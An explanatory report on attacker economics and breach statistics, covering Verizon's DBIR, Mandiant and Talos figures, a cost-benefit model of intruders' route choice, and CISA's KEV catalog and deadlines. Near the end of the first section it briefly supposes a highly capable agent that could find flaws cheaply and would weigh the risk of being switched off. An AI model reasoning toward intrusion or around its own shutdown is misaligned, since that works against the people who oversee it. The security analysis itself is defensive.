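# Attacker economics and the dominance of known techniques in real breach data

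## What counts as a known technique, and what breach data are asked to show

A data breach is a security incident in which investigators confirm that data reached someone unauthorized to have it. Security firms and government agencies have collected breach records for about two decades. In most of these collections, intruders tend to get in by tricking an employee, logging in with someone else's password, or exploiting a software flaw that the victim could already have fixed. The ranking of these methods changes. For example, software flaws overtook stolen passwords in Verizon's 2026 breach report, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

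Attackers may favor known techniques because they have budgets and deadlines, and a familiar method that works costs less than developing a new one. If so, a defender may do well enough by working through a list of known attacks and closing each one. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "known" and "well enough" mean, and people use both terms loosely.

### An intrusion from start to finish

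In most intrusions, the intruder gets in, moves around inside the victim's network, and then carries out their aim. The February 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a US company that processes medical payments, followed this pattern. Andrew Witty, chief executive of its parent company UnitedHealth, told the US Senate that criminals used compromised credentials on 12 February to enter a portal for remote access to desktops. The portal lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, in addition to a password. The criminals then moved to other systems and copied data out. Nine days after getting in, they released ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for unlocking them.

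Specialists call the first means of entry the initial access vector. The three steps are a simplification. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATT&CK, a catalog of techniques that attackers have used, sorted by the attacker's immediate goal. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, attackers pursue these goals in no fixed order and may not pursue all of them in a single intrusion.

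Phishing is sending a message that tricks its recipient into giving something away or running something harmful. A typical example is an email that claims to come from the payroll department and links to a copy of the company's login page. Stolen credentials are usernames and passwords that an attacker has obtained by any means, like those used to log in to the portal at Change Healthcare.

A vulnerability is a flaw in hardware or software that lets someone do what the designers meant to prevent. On 8 January 2025, Ivanti disclosed one in its VPN devices, which let employees reach an office network from outside. The flaw was a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes data past the end of the memory reserved for it, and it could let an outsider run commands on the device without a password. Its public identifier, or CVE, is CVE-2025-0282. Ivanti released a patch, or correction,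 for it. An exploit is the working code or procedure that uses a flaw to gain access or control, and developing one can take a lot of work. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that an input that crashes a program may be useless to an attacker, and that an exploit that works on a test machine may fail against a hardened target.

*Ivanti Connect Secure VPN Targeted in New Zero-Day Exploitation* (Wolfram, Murchie and colleagues, 2025) found that intruders were using the Ivanti flaw from mid-December 2024, about three weeks before the disclosure. In those weeks it was a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers use before the vendor has issued a fix. Once the patch was out, it became an n-day, a publicly known vulnerability that has a patch but remains open on every device whose owner has not installed it. Definitions vary slightly.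 NIST's *zero day attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, requires only that the vulnerability be "previously unknown" and does not mention a fix.

### Defence by list

Enumerated defence means listing known attacks and blocking each one. An antivirus program that compares files with a list of known viruses does this. So does an IT department that patches each vulnerability in the KEV catalog, where the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists vulnerabilities that have been exploited.

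Marcus Ranum, an early designer of firewalls, called relying on lists of bad things "Enumerating Badness" in 2005 and ranked it among the dumbest ideas in computer security. In a passage reproduced in Tech for Nonprofits' *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), he compared the more than 75,000 viruses covered by a typical antivirus package with the about 30 legitimate programs on his own machine, and argued that it would be easier to list the 30 and block everything else. According to Coding Horror's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, he considered lists of bad things acceptable for spot fixes but "fatally flawed" as the main defence.

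A list of known techniques holds only what somebody has already seen, and a creative attacker may use something else. This is probably a more serious problem than the list's length, since computers handle long lists easily. MITRE's own staff share the worry. In *MITRE ATT&CK*, Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) call coverage of every technique in the catalog unrealistic and warn defenders not to treat a completed checklist as "done". In one of their examples, an intruder who wants to learn how a Windows machine connects to its network can run a standard command, ipconfig, or get the same details through PowerShell, another tool built into Windows. A defender who watches only for ipconfig will miss the PowerShell method. They add that the vast majority of incidents never become public, so a catalog that relies on public reports has gaps nobody can measure.

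Ranum's alternative also has a weakness, because an intruder with a stolen password works from a permitted account and can often use permitted programs. Strom and colleagues note that using a valid account would rarely justify an alert by itself. A list of approved software might have stopped the ransomware at Change Healthcare from running, but it would not have prevented the intruder from logging in.

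### New flaw, new technique or new goal

An attack can be new in the specific flaw it uses, in its technique, or in its goal. Strom and colleagues similarly distinguish "tactics", the attacker's reasons for acting, from "techniques", the means, and place databases of individual exploits at a lower level than both.

Attackers' goals do change, though slowly. The first release of MITRE's ATT&CK in 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics, mainly described intruders who wanted to steal information. Ransomware and disk-wiping attacks did not fit, and in 2019 MITRE added a tactic named Impact for attacks that damage data or disable systems. A defender who had prepared only for theft would have watched for data leaving the network but had less reason to keep backups out of an intruder's reach.

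Only the specific flaw was new in the Ivanti case. Breaking in through software that faces the internet is a standard entry in ATT&CK. The type of flaw was old too. A month later, CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* (2025) gave CVE-2025-0282 as an example of a buffer overflow, which CISA and the FBI call "unforgivable" because the industry has had effective remedies for twenty years. Once inside, the intruders collected passwords and moved on to other machines, much as the criminals at Change Healthcare had moved on from the portal. Wolfram and colleagues attribute the campaign to UNC5221, a suspected Chinese espionage group that had exploited two other flaws in the same product about a year earlier. By November 2026 the group had a new name, Armory Castle, and another zero-day, in VMware's vCenter, which administrators use to manage virtual machines. It exploited that flaw for months before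 a patch came out, as Markovic (2026) reported in *VMware vCenter zero-day exploited for months before patch (CVE-2026-123890)*.

Known techniques can dominate a set of incidents even when the flaws exploited in them were previously unknown. The difference matters to defenders. Ivanti's customers could not have prevented the December 2024 intrusion by patching, because no patch existed. Ivanti's integrity checker, which looks for altered system files, and other security monitoring exposed the intrusion. These defences did not require prior knowledge of the flaw because they looked for what intruders do after entry, but this also meant they caught the attack only once the intruders were inside.

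Zero-days as a group also seem to rely mostly on known techniques. Google's Project Zero, a team that studies them, reviewed the 58 detected and disclosed in 2021. Each flaw was new when attackers used it, but Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, judged only two novel in method, one for the sophistication of its exploit and the other for its sandbox escape. Thirty-nine were memory corruption bugs, a class that includes buffer overflows and that attackers have relied on for decades. Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days* reports that 17 of the 41 zero-days found in 2022 were variants of previously reported vulnerabilities. These figures may overstate how familiar zero-days are, because they cover only those that were detected, and new methods are presumably harder to detect. Stone concedes that nobody knows what proportion is missing.

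Some breaches fit more than one category. In November 2026, SonicWall fixed an exploited flaw in its VPN service that lets attackers skip multi-factor authentication, but only if they already have a working password (Zorz, 2026, *Exploited SonicWall SSL-VPN flaw lets attackers bypass SAML-enforced MFA (CVE-2026-19868)*). An analyst who must record one initial access vector could count such a case under exploited vulnerabilities or stolen credentials, and that choice changes the totals.

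### The attacker's choice

On the economic account, an attacker compares the available routes and takes the one with the highest value of

**pV − c − dL**

where p is the chance that the route succeeds, V is what success is worth to the attacker, c is the cost of the attempt, d is the chance of detection, and L is what the attacker loses if detected. If every route comes out below zero, the attacker leaves this victim alone.

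In an invented example, a ransomware gang expects to make $500,000 from a successful attack and would lose $200,000 in servers, tools and access if a defender caught it.

| Route | p | c | d | pV − c − dL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Password bought on a criminal market | 0.30 | $1,000 | 0.05 | $139,000 |
| Exploit for an n-day in an unpatched VPN device | 0.35 | $20,000 | 0.10 | $135,000 |
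| New zero-day in the same device | 0.90 | $1,000,000 | 0.02 | −$554,000 |

The gang would be foolish to buy the zero-day, even though it works three times as often as the password and is the hardest to detect. If the victim adds multi-factor authentication, the password becomes useless and the gang switches to the n-day, which is called substitution. The gang's expected profit falls by only $4,000, so blocking one technique on the list achieves almost nothing. If the victim also installs the patch, only the zero-day is left, and using it is unprofitable. An incomplete list can therefore be enough if it covers every technique that is profitable for the attacker.

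That result is sensitive to both the value of the access and the cost of the exploit. An intelligence service that values the same access at $5 million would expect about $1.7 million from the n-day and $3.5 million from the zero-day, so it would buy the zero-day even if the other routes were available. With these numbers, the zero-day becomes the better choice when V exceeds about $1.75 million. If the gang could use one zero-day on fifty victims before a patch appeared, the cost per victim would be $20,000 and the expected profit $426,000 each, three times the expected profit from using the password. If someone could produce the exploit for less than $307,000, it would be the gang's best route even against a single victim.

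A mass attacker can profit from any of many victims and skip a difficult one, whereas a targeted attacker needs a particular victim and has to keep looking for a way in. In *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling*, Allodi (2017) makes a related distinction between commodified attacks, which use tools the attacker can buy ready-made, and tailored attacks, which need engineering for the target. Allodi objects that most models of attackers let them pick any existing vulnerability, when in practice they exploit a small fraction.

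Allodi also brings in time. In a toy model of an attack on an industrial plant, the intruder first breaks into the ordinary office computers, which yields a fraction α of the total value V. Going on to the machinery adds

p₂(1 − α)Ve^(−δt) − C₂

where p₂ is the chance that this second phase succeeds, C₂ is its cost, t is the time it takes, and δ measures the attacker's impatience. Allodi sets V at 1,000, C₂ at 200, and both p₂ and δ at 0.8. If the office computers already yield half the value, going further pays only when it takes less than about 0.87 units of time. If they yield three quarters or more, it never pays. A state with a δ close to zero can afford to wait, which fits the impression that criminals settle for ransomware while the patient work of reaching machinery falls to governments.

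Real prices give some idea of c at the top of the market. Pesoli and colleagues cite the broker Crowdfense, which in 2024 offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days and up to $3 million for one in Chrome. Those sums buy exclusive, working capability, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary flaw costs to find. The same paper lists known vulnerabilities, credentials, social engineering and insiders among the routes that can be cheaper than a custom exploit.

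The rule assumes that attackers can estimate p and d, although Allodi notes that attackers who tailor their attacks often know very little about the network they are entering. It also treats a one-in-ten chance of $10 million as equal to a certain $1 million, though some attackers would much prefer the certain $1 million. A more serious problem is that outsiders cannot observe V or L, so they can make almost any choice look rational afterwards by guessing how much the attacker wanted the prize. A count of break-ins by stolen password is consistent with the rule but hardly tests it. Better evidence comes from cases in which a cost changed and we can see whether attackers changed their behavior.

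### What "adequate" could mean

Two questions follow. Does the rule make enumerated defence adequate in practice? And would it bind an agent far more capable than today's attackers?

An "adequate" defence can mean one that keeps average losses tolerable, which is roughly what an insurer with thousands of clients cares about, or one that prevents any catastrophic failure, which is what matters for a power grid. A defence can meet one of these standards and fail the other. UnitedHealth faced more than 450,000 intrusion attempts a year, by Witty's account in Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk*. If a company's defences stopped all but one attempt in a million, and each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of 450,000 attempts would succeed within the year would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^450,000, or about 36 percent. Whether that is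 adequate depends on how much harm a single success can do, and at Change Healthcare one success exposed the data of perhaps a third of the country.

Breach counts are mostly evidence about the average breach. They usually give a small breach the same weight as an enormous one, and the worst events are too rare for their frequency to be estimated reliably. A catastrophic breach also doesn't require a novel attack. The Change Healthcare intruders used a stolen password on a portal that lacked multi-factor authentication, a safeguard that any competent security checklist would include but that the company had not finished putting in place.

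Breach records describe attackers who faced the costs of their time, and a more capable agent might face different ones. If it could find new flaws for almost nothing, it might follow the same rule and still choose the route that the gang in the table could not afford. A gang that gets caught also loses only its servers and sometimes its members' freedom, whereas an agent that people can switch off might lose any chance of achieving its goals, which could make it more cautious than criminals are.

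## Verizon's breach reports: how intruders get in

The best-known count of how intruders get in comes from the Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR), which the US telecoms company Verizon has published every year since 2008. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers 31,861 security incidents between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025, of which 22,625 were confirmed breaches. The *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) covered 10,626 confirmed breaches, fewer than half as many.

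### How a breach becomes a record

Almost a hundred organizations send Verizon their cases. The contributors include police forces, cyber insurers, government agencies and incident-response firms, which victims hire to investigate and repair a break-in. They leave out anything that would identify a victim. Verizon adds its own investigations and incidents that victims have disclosed publicly.

These organizations describe attacks in different ways, so Verizon records them all in one scheme called VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing. A VERIS record has fields for who acted, what they did, which assets they affected, and whether those assets lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. Actions fall into seven families: hacking, malware, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. Each family has narrower varieties, such as exploiting a vulnerability or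 using stolen credentials.

Verizon would probably record the Change Healthcare attack as the work of an external criminal group that used stolen credentials (hacking) and ransomware (malware) against servers, exposing data and taking systems offline. Because one breach can involve several actions, the percentages for different actions can add up to more than 100.

Some contributors fill in VERIS records themselves. Others send cases in their own format, and Verizon converts them, partly with automated mapping. For each contributor that uses its own format, someone has to decide which VERIS categories match the contributor's.

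Verizon includes an incident in the dataset only if it is confirmed, falls within the twelve-month window and has at least one known family of action. The record normally also needs at least seven details filled in across 34 fields. Verizon waives this requirement for confirmed breaches, so the dataset can include breaches that investigators learned very little about. It excludes attacks on private individuals unless they also harmed an organization.

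### The 2026 figures

Verizon's count of first steps excludes breaches that came from employees' errors or misuse, since nobody had to break in. Of the roughly 20,000 breaches that remain, 31 percent began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20 percent a year earlier. Phishing was next at 16 percent. Credential abuse, which means logging in with stolen credentials, fell from 22 percent to 13 percent. Pretexting accounted for 6 percent.

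In pretexting, the attacker deceives someone in a live exchange. A caller might pretend to be an employee who has lost a phone and talk the help desk into resetting a password. Phishing, as VERIS defines it, needs no live exchange because the attacker sends a message and waits. Verizon added pretexting to its list of first steps in 2026 because several prominent ransomware attacks had started that way. Many such calls end with the attacker logging in, and Verizon previously counted some of them as credential abuse. Without the new category, credential abuse would have been 16 percent. About a third of its apparent fall therefore comes from the recoding, but exploitation leads by a wide margin with or without the new category.

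The 13 percent also understates how much intruders rely on passwords. Credential abuse occurs at some point in 39 percent of breaches, so in about two thirds of those, the intruder had already got in some other way. Exploitation, by contrast, occurs at some point in 32 percent of breaches, almost the same as its share of first steps. This suggests that intruders use exploits mainly to get in and passwords to move around afterwards. As Verizon warns, it would be a mistake for a company to put off multi-factor authentication in favor of patching because of the 2026 ranking.

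Entry methods vary a good deal by industry and region. Exploitation was the first step in 20 percent of healthcare breaches and 42 percent of retail ones. Credential abuse was the first step in 25 percent of breaches in Asia and the Pacific but only 6 percent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Verizon cautions that these differences partly reflect which contributors work in a region or industry and what victims there have to report.

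The four global shares add up to 66 percent. The remaining third matters for the question of novelty because it could include a method that nobody recognized. Some of it is presumably ordinary, such as malicious downloads, and some seems to be breaches whose first step nobody established.

Verizon says it leaves unknown values out of its sample sizes, but its initial-access chart appears not to follow that rule strictly. The chart's base of 20,023 breaches is almost exactly the 22,625 total minus the breaches that Verizon classes as errors, privilege misuse, and lost or stolen equipment. Yet Verizon could name the variety of action in only 19,550 breaches of all kinds, including errors and misuse. The chart's base therefore probably includes breaches with an unknown start. If the whole missing third had an unknown start, exploitation would account for 47 percent of the breaches with a known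 start.

### What earlier editions found

The three latest editions give these shares for how intruders first got in. The 2024 column comes from Verdict's *Verizon data breach report highlights human element risks*, and the 2025 column comes from Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025). Tenable is a security company that contributed data to Verizon's 2025 edition.

| First step | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
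| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credential abuse | 38% | 22% | 13% (16% under the old coding) |
| Exploitation of vulnerabilities | 14% | 20% | 31% |
| Phishing | 15% | 16% | 16% |
| Pretexting | not listed | not listed | 6% |

Phishing's share has hardly changed. Exploitation's share has risen every year from a low base. Verizon described the 14 percent in the 2024 edition as a 180 percent increase, which implies about 5 percent the year before. Credential abuse had its biggest fall, 16 points, in the 2025 edition and lost first place a year later. That is a steep one-year drop for a technique that thousands of attackers use, and a change in counting may account for part of it. Verizon called the measure "ways in" in 2024 and "initial access vectors" in 2025.

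Much of the press coverage presented the 2026 result as the end of stolen credentials' long run in first place. Help Net Security, citing Verizon, reported that credential theft had lost the top spot for the first time in the DBIR's 19-year history. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* went further and put stolen credentials in first place for the publication's entire history.

Credential abuse was the leading initial access vector in the 2024 and 2025 editions of Verizon's DBIR, and perhaps in whatever earlier editions used the measure. The DBIR doesn't support the claim that it led for 19 years, because there is no 19-year series of initial access vectors. The report describes tracking them "for a few years now" and calls credential abuse only "the previous leader". *Results and Analysis*, part of the 2024 edition, presents the ways-in analysis as Verizon's own creation.

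The correction affects how much can be inferred from the figures about attackers' economics. The record shows a few years in which the share of the leading method fell from 38 percent to 13. Nineteen years in first place would have suggested that stolen passwords kept a cost advantage despite enormous changes in software and defences. The same few techniques keep filling the ranking, but their order appears to be quite unstable.

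### How much of the rise is real?

The shift fits the economic account, in which attackers switch to unpatched devices as multi-factor authentication spreads. That may well be what happened, but a change in the dataset could produce a similar pattern.

For the 2026 edition, Verizon recruited more contributors and expanded its bulk collection of data on ransomware gangs and on large extortion and espionage campaigns. In such a campaign, one group may use a single flaw against many victims. In 2025, for example, a ransomware gang exploited a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a set of programs for running a company's finances and other operations, and compromised more than 100 organizations. A count of breaches includes the gang's choice of method once for each victim. Each method's share of breaches can therefore change sharply when a few groups compromise more victims than usual or when Verizon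 gets better at finding their victims.

As a rough calculation, suppose that about 17,270 of the 20,023 breaches had the previous year's mix, in which 20 percent started with exploitation, and that the other 2,750 all came from newly collected campaigns that used exploits. Exploitation would then reach 31 percent without any change in how other attackers behaved. Credential abuse would fall from 22 percent to 19, because the total would be larger, but Verizon's figure under the old coding is 16 percent. Extra campaign data could therefore explain the entire rise in exploitation but only about half of the fall in credential abuse. It would also take about 27 campaigns the size of the Oracle one, which seems like a lot.

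Bulk data on ransomware gangs could have the opposite effect. A gang that claims a victim has no reason to explain how it got in, so these cases would tend to add breaches with an unknown entry method and lower every share. Some of the claims may also be false. When Verizon compared gangs' lists of victims with payments into their cryptocurrency wallets, the median gang had collected from about 9 percent of the victims it named, whereas 31 percent of ransomware victims in another Verizon sample had paid. Verizon suspects that gangs repost old breaches and invent new ones to look more successful. It also notes that victims who pay quickly may never appear on a list, which would lower the 9 percent too.

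Changes in how Verizon codes breaches can also have large effects on the figures. In the 2025 edition, network equipment was a target in 0.3 percent of breaches. Verizon later moved some remote-access devices from the "server" category to "network", and the figure for the same year became 1.5 percent. A single change like that can't explain the rise in exploitation, which is much too large, has gone on too long, and began before the 2026 expansion, but the exact size of the rise in the latest year is less certain.

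### Why other investigators get different numbers

The 2026 change in Verizon's data looks less dramatic beside the annual report from Mandiant, an incident-response firm owned by Google. In *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, exploits were the most common way in for the sixth consecutive year, at 32 percent. Exploits had been more common than stolen credentials among Mandiant's clients for years before the same became true in the DBIR.

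The rest of Mandiant's ranking differs more. SecurityWeek reports that voice phishing and similar tricks accounted for 11 percent, prior compromise for 10 percent, stolen credentials for 9 percent and email phishing for 6 percent. Email phishing was at 14 percent the year before, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026).

Part of the difference comes from who the victims are. Mandiant sees organizations that hire a specialist firm, and presumably more of the difficult cases. Espionage groups made up 16 percent of the attacker clusters it observed in 2025, double the share of the year before. The DBIR includes many small victims. Verizon knew the victim's size in only about a third of cases, and about 94 percent of those breaches hit organizations with no more than 1,000 employees. Small firms may have weaker passwords and less that interests spies. Exploitation was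 the first step in 26 percent of their breaches.

The categories also differ. Mandiant records "prior compromise" as the starting point in a tenth of its cases, meaning that another group had already broken in and passed on its access. This category doesn't show how the first group got in, which could have been through phishing, a stolen password or something new. The median time between the first group's entry and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

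Verizon's 31 percent for exploitation and Mandiant's 32 percent may be close partly by coincidence. Mandiant's shares cover only investigations in which it identified how the intruder got in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. If Verizon's base includes breaches with no known entry point, its comparable figure would be higher, perhaps as high as the 47 percent calculated above.

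*IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026), from Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, ranks phishing first instead. Phishing accounted for more than a third of the cases in which investigators could determine how the intruder got in. It had last ranked first in the second quarter of 2025. Health care and public administration each made up 24 percent of Talos's cases, but this mix of sectors probably doesn't explain the result, because exploitation was more common than phishing in both sectors in the DBIR, by 20 percent to 14 in health care and by 40 to 20 in public administration.

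Timing may explain more of the difference. Talos's figures cover the first three months of 2026, after the DBIR's window had closed, and a single firm's quarterly caseload can change a lot by chance. Talos also counts attacks that it helps to stop early. In 18 percent of its cases that quarter, intruders appeared to be preparing to use ransomware but never encrypted any files. The DBIR counts such a case as a breach only if someone confirms that data got out. A method that often works for getting in but often leads to the intruders being caught would therefore rank higher at Talos than at Verizon.

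Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) found that weaknesses in identity, such as poorly protected accounts, played a material role in almost 90 percent of investigations. This figure counts any such contribution at any stage, so it is compatible with Verizon's finding that credential abuse was the first step in only 13 percent of breaches.

All these investigators find that intruders get in mainly by exploiting software flaws, tricking people, and using other people's logins. Their agreement is decent evidence that these routes are common, but weaker evidence that there are no others, because the investigators all learn about intrusions in roughly the same way, after a victim has noticed something wrong.

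### Zero-days and n-days in one category

The 31 percent for exploitation combines zero-days and n-days, because VERIS has one variety for exploiting a vulnerability and the initial-access count does not separate the two. The figure therefore can't show what share of breaches patching would have prevented. The Oracle flaw was a zero-day when the gang started using it, and its victims count toward the same total as a company that had ignored a patch for three years.

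Verizon has attributed much of the earlier rises in vulnerability exploitation to zero-days. Alex Pinto, who leads the DBIR team, attributed the jump in the 2024 edition to "the use of zero-day vulnerabilities by ransomware actors", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Exploitation of vulnerabilities almost tripled as a source of data breaches*. The main example was MOVEit, a file-transfer program. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) again attributed part of the increase to zero-days, this time in edge devices, which sit between a company's network and the internet. Edge devices and VPNs accounted for 22 percent of exploited vulnerabilities in that edition, up from 3 percent, according to Tenable.

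The 2026 report shifted its emphasis to slow patching. The evidence comes from scans of more than 13,000 organizations for vulnerabilities in CISA's KEV catalog, not from the breach records. The scans show that many known vulnerabilities stay unpatched, but not how many of the breaches in the 31 percent began with one. The breach data alone are compatible with n-days making up nearly all of that 31 percent or only a modest part of it.

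This gap is serious for a defender working through a list of patches. It matters less for the claim that attackers stick to known techniques, since they can use an old technique to exploit a new flaw. But the DBIR alone cannot show that most intruders use flaws their victims could already have fixed.

### What never reaches the record

In an appendix to the 2026 DBIR, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers against treating the report's percentages as probabilities. An attack appears in the dataset only if it succeeded, someone noticed it, and the case reached a contributor and passed Verizon's quality rules. Ransomware was present in 48 percent of breaches, but this does not mean that a company has a 48 percent chance of suffering a ransomware attack.

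The same filter changes the apparent popularity of each method. Suppose attackers try method i on Nᵢ occasions, that each attempt succeeds with probability sᵢ, and that each success reaches the dataset with probability qᵢ. The method's share of recorded breaches is then

**Nᵢsᵢqᵢ / Σⱼ Nⱼsⱼqⱼ**

where the sum runs over all methods. Attackers choose only N. Defenders have a large influence on s and q.

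Phishing attempts far outnumber the breaches that begin with phishing. One of the DBIR's supplementary samples, from companies that filter email, contains about 3.7 billion email attacks, most of them plain phishing. Phishing was the first step in about 3,200 recorded breaches. If the filters improved, phishing's share of breaches would fall even if attackers sent as many messages as before. A shift in the DBIR's shares can therefore reflect a change in what attackers do, what defenders stop, or what investigators find, and readers cannot tell which from the shares alone.

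The chance of being noticed matters most for new methods. In an invented example, attackers succeed 900 times with familiar methods and 100 times with a new one. Victims and contributors detect half of the familiar intrusions but only 5 percent of the new ones, because security products don't yet look for them. The dataset then contains 450 familiar cases and 5 new ones, so the new method accounts for 10 percent of successful intrusions but only about 1 percent of recorded cases.

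The size of this distortion in the real figures depends on the attacker's aim. A ransomware gang that encrypts files has to reveal itself to get paid, so its victims will know about the attack however unusual the entry was. Ransomware appears in nearly half of all recorded breaches, so if gangs widely used a new way in, there would at least be a noticeable number of unexplained cases. For ordinary extortion, the DBIR is therefore better evidence than the invented example might suggest.

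The DBIR covers espionage least well, and espionage is where a state would be most likely to use a new technique. Spies try to stay hidden, and in Mandiant's 2025 espionage cases the median intruder had been inside for 122 days before discovery, compared with 14 days across all cases. The median was also 122 days for North Koreans who had obtained remote IT jobs under false identities. These medians exclude intruders who were never found. Verizon also acknowledges that classified breaches are less likely to reach its dataset than publicly disclosed ones.

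### Where a new method would end up

Even when a victim notices a breach, the record may not show that the method was new. If investigators can't work out how the intruder got in, the first step is recorded as "unknown". Verizon treats "unknown" as "unmeasured", which is reasonable for estimating the shares of familiar methods if the unknown cases resemble the known ones. But new methods are probably harder to identify than old ones, so they are likely to be overrepresented among the unknown cases.

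Investigators may also mistake a later step for the first. Verizon counts the earliest action it can determine. An intruder might get into a server through an unfamiliar flaw, delete the traces, copy an administrator's password and log in with it the next day. If the records show only the login, the case will probably be counted as credential abuse. Verizon notes that in simple attacks on web applications, it often doesn't know how the attackers obtained the credentials. Credential abuse means that a password worked, but the attacker could have obtained it from a criminal market or through a technique no one has described.

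A new method may go into an old category even when investigators understand it well. In a ClickFix attack, a web page imitates the test that asks visitors to prove they are human, but tells them to open a command window and paste in a line of text that downloads malware. Verizon treats this as a newer form of baiting, an existing type of social action in which attackers set up a convincing page or download and wait for victims. This is sensible because the underlying trick is old, but readers of the totals would not learn that victims had started running the attackers' commands themselves, which calls for different defences from those used against fake login pages.

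Verizon's initial-access figures may leave out the North Korean workers who got into companies by being hired. Verizon estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that these workers number in the low thousands. It lists fraud by employees among the growing risks in its section on privilege misuse, but the initial-access figures exclude misuse. If Verizon codes these cases as misuse, this unusual and fairly successful way into a company has no effect on the shares for exploitation, phishing or credentials.

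VERIS has an "other" category, which ranks second among all actions in the 2026 ranking, after ransomware. Verizon describes it as a "parking spot" for hacking and malware that its analysts know occurred but could not classify, and says it contains nothing exotic. That is probably true of most of these cases, but analysts who lacked the information to classify an action also couldn't rule out that it was new.

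The DBIR acknowledges most of these limits. It does not claim that its findings represent all breaches, and it describes its work as exploring data rather than testing hypotheses. It says that it uses a convenience sample and that ransomware may be overrepresented because so many examples are available. Its margin of error for breaches, plus or minus 0.9 percentage points, covers only random sampling error, so it would stay the same if every contributor were missing the same kind of attack.

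They argue that an insurer, a police force and an incident-response firm each see different victims, so their combined cases should be closer to reality than any single contributor's records. Combining cases works well against biases that differ between contributors, such as Mandiant's towards difficult cases or an insurer's towards small clients. It does much less to correct a bias they share, and none of them can report an intrusion that nobody noticed.

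Verizon also has experts review the findings, and applies the rule of thumb that "when we hear hooves, we think horses, not zebras". According to a footnote, a unique finding is more likely to come from something mundane, such as a data collection problem, than from an unexpected result. For a dataset with over 22,000 breaches in dozens of original formats, that is surely right most of the time. It also means that reviewers would have good reason to suspect a mistake when they saw the first few breaches that used a new technique.

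## CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities

Verizon's breach figures combine zero-days and n-days. Lists of exploited vulnerabilities can help separate them because each entry names a specific flaw and has a date. The most influential list is the KEV catalog, which CISA launched on 3 November 2021. It is a nearly pure example of enumerated defence, since it lists flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and sets a deadline for fixing each one.

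### How a flaw gets listed

For more than a decade, organizations usually decided what to patch first by CVSS score, which rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching, more precision* points out that a flaw can score 9.8 without anyone ever exploiting it. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive that set up the catalog, told agencies to start with the flaws that attackers use. CISA estimated that these were less than 4 percent of all vulnerabilities with a CVE. Some of the most damaging attacks had also chained several flaws with medium or low scores, which an agency sorting by severity would have patched last.

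CISA lists a vulnerability if it has a CVE, there is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and there is a clear remedy, usually a patch. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* counts a failed attempt as exploitation, even against a honeypot (a decoy machine that researchers set up to attract attackers). It does not count scanning the internet for vulnerable machines or publishing demonstration code. A listing therefore shows that someone tried to exploit the vulnerability, but not that anyone suffered a breach.

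CISA almost never removes entries, so the catalog is a cumulative record. It removes an entry only if the vendor's patch causes more trouble than the flaw, and restores it once the vendor has corrected the patch. CISA warns that adding an old flaw does not mean anyone is exploiting it now.

### What agencies have to do

A binding operational directive is compulsory for civilian agencies of the US executive branch, but it does not cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems. BOD 22-01 gave agencies two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE dated from before 2021. CISA granted no waivers, and agencies had to take any machine they couldn't fix off the network. CISA (2021) also urged businesses and state and local governments to prioritize the listed flaws, but could not require them to.

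On 10 June 2026, CISA issued BOD 26-04. It revokes two earlier directives, according to ExecutiveGov, and CISA (2026) describes it as harmonizing BOD 22-01 with an older directive on internet-facing systems. Deadlines now depend on whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether outsiders can reach the machine from the internet, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives total or partial control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all sixteen combinations, which reduce to these eight rows.

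| Reachable from the internet | Automatable | Control gained | Deadline if in the KEV catalog | Deadline if not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus forensic check | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus forensic check | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus forensic check | 60 days |
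| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

These questions match the attacker's sum, pV − c − dL, fairly well. An attack is more likely to succeed against a machine that anyone can reach, total control makes the prize more valuable, and automation spreads the cost of an exploit over many victims. A KEV listing is evidence that at least one attacker has already found the flaw worth using.

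The "not in the catalog" column is a change from BOD 22-01, which set deadlines only for listed flaws. An agency now has three days to fix an internet-facing, automatable flaw that gives an attacker total control, even if nobody has seen it exploited. The rule still depends on a list, though, because the flaw must have a CVE.

The forensic check requires agencies to look for signs that someone compromised a machine before it was patched. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, the accompanying guidance recommends saving the contents of the machine's memory before patching, because shutting the machine down would erase them. It also recommends finishing a report within 72 hours of the listing.

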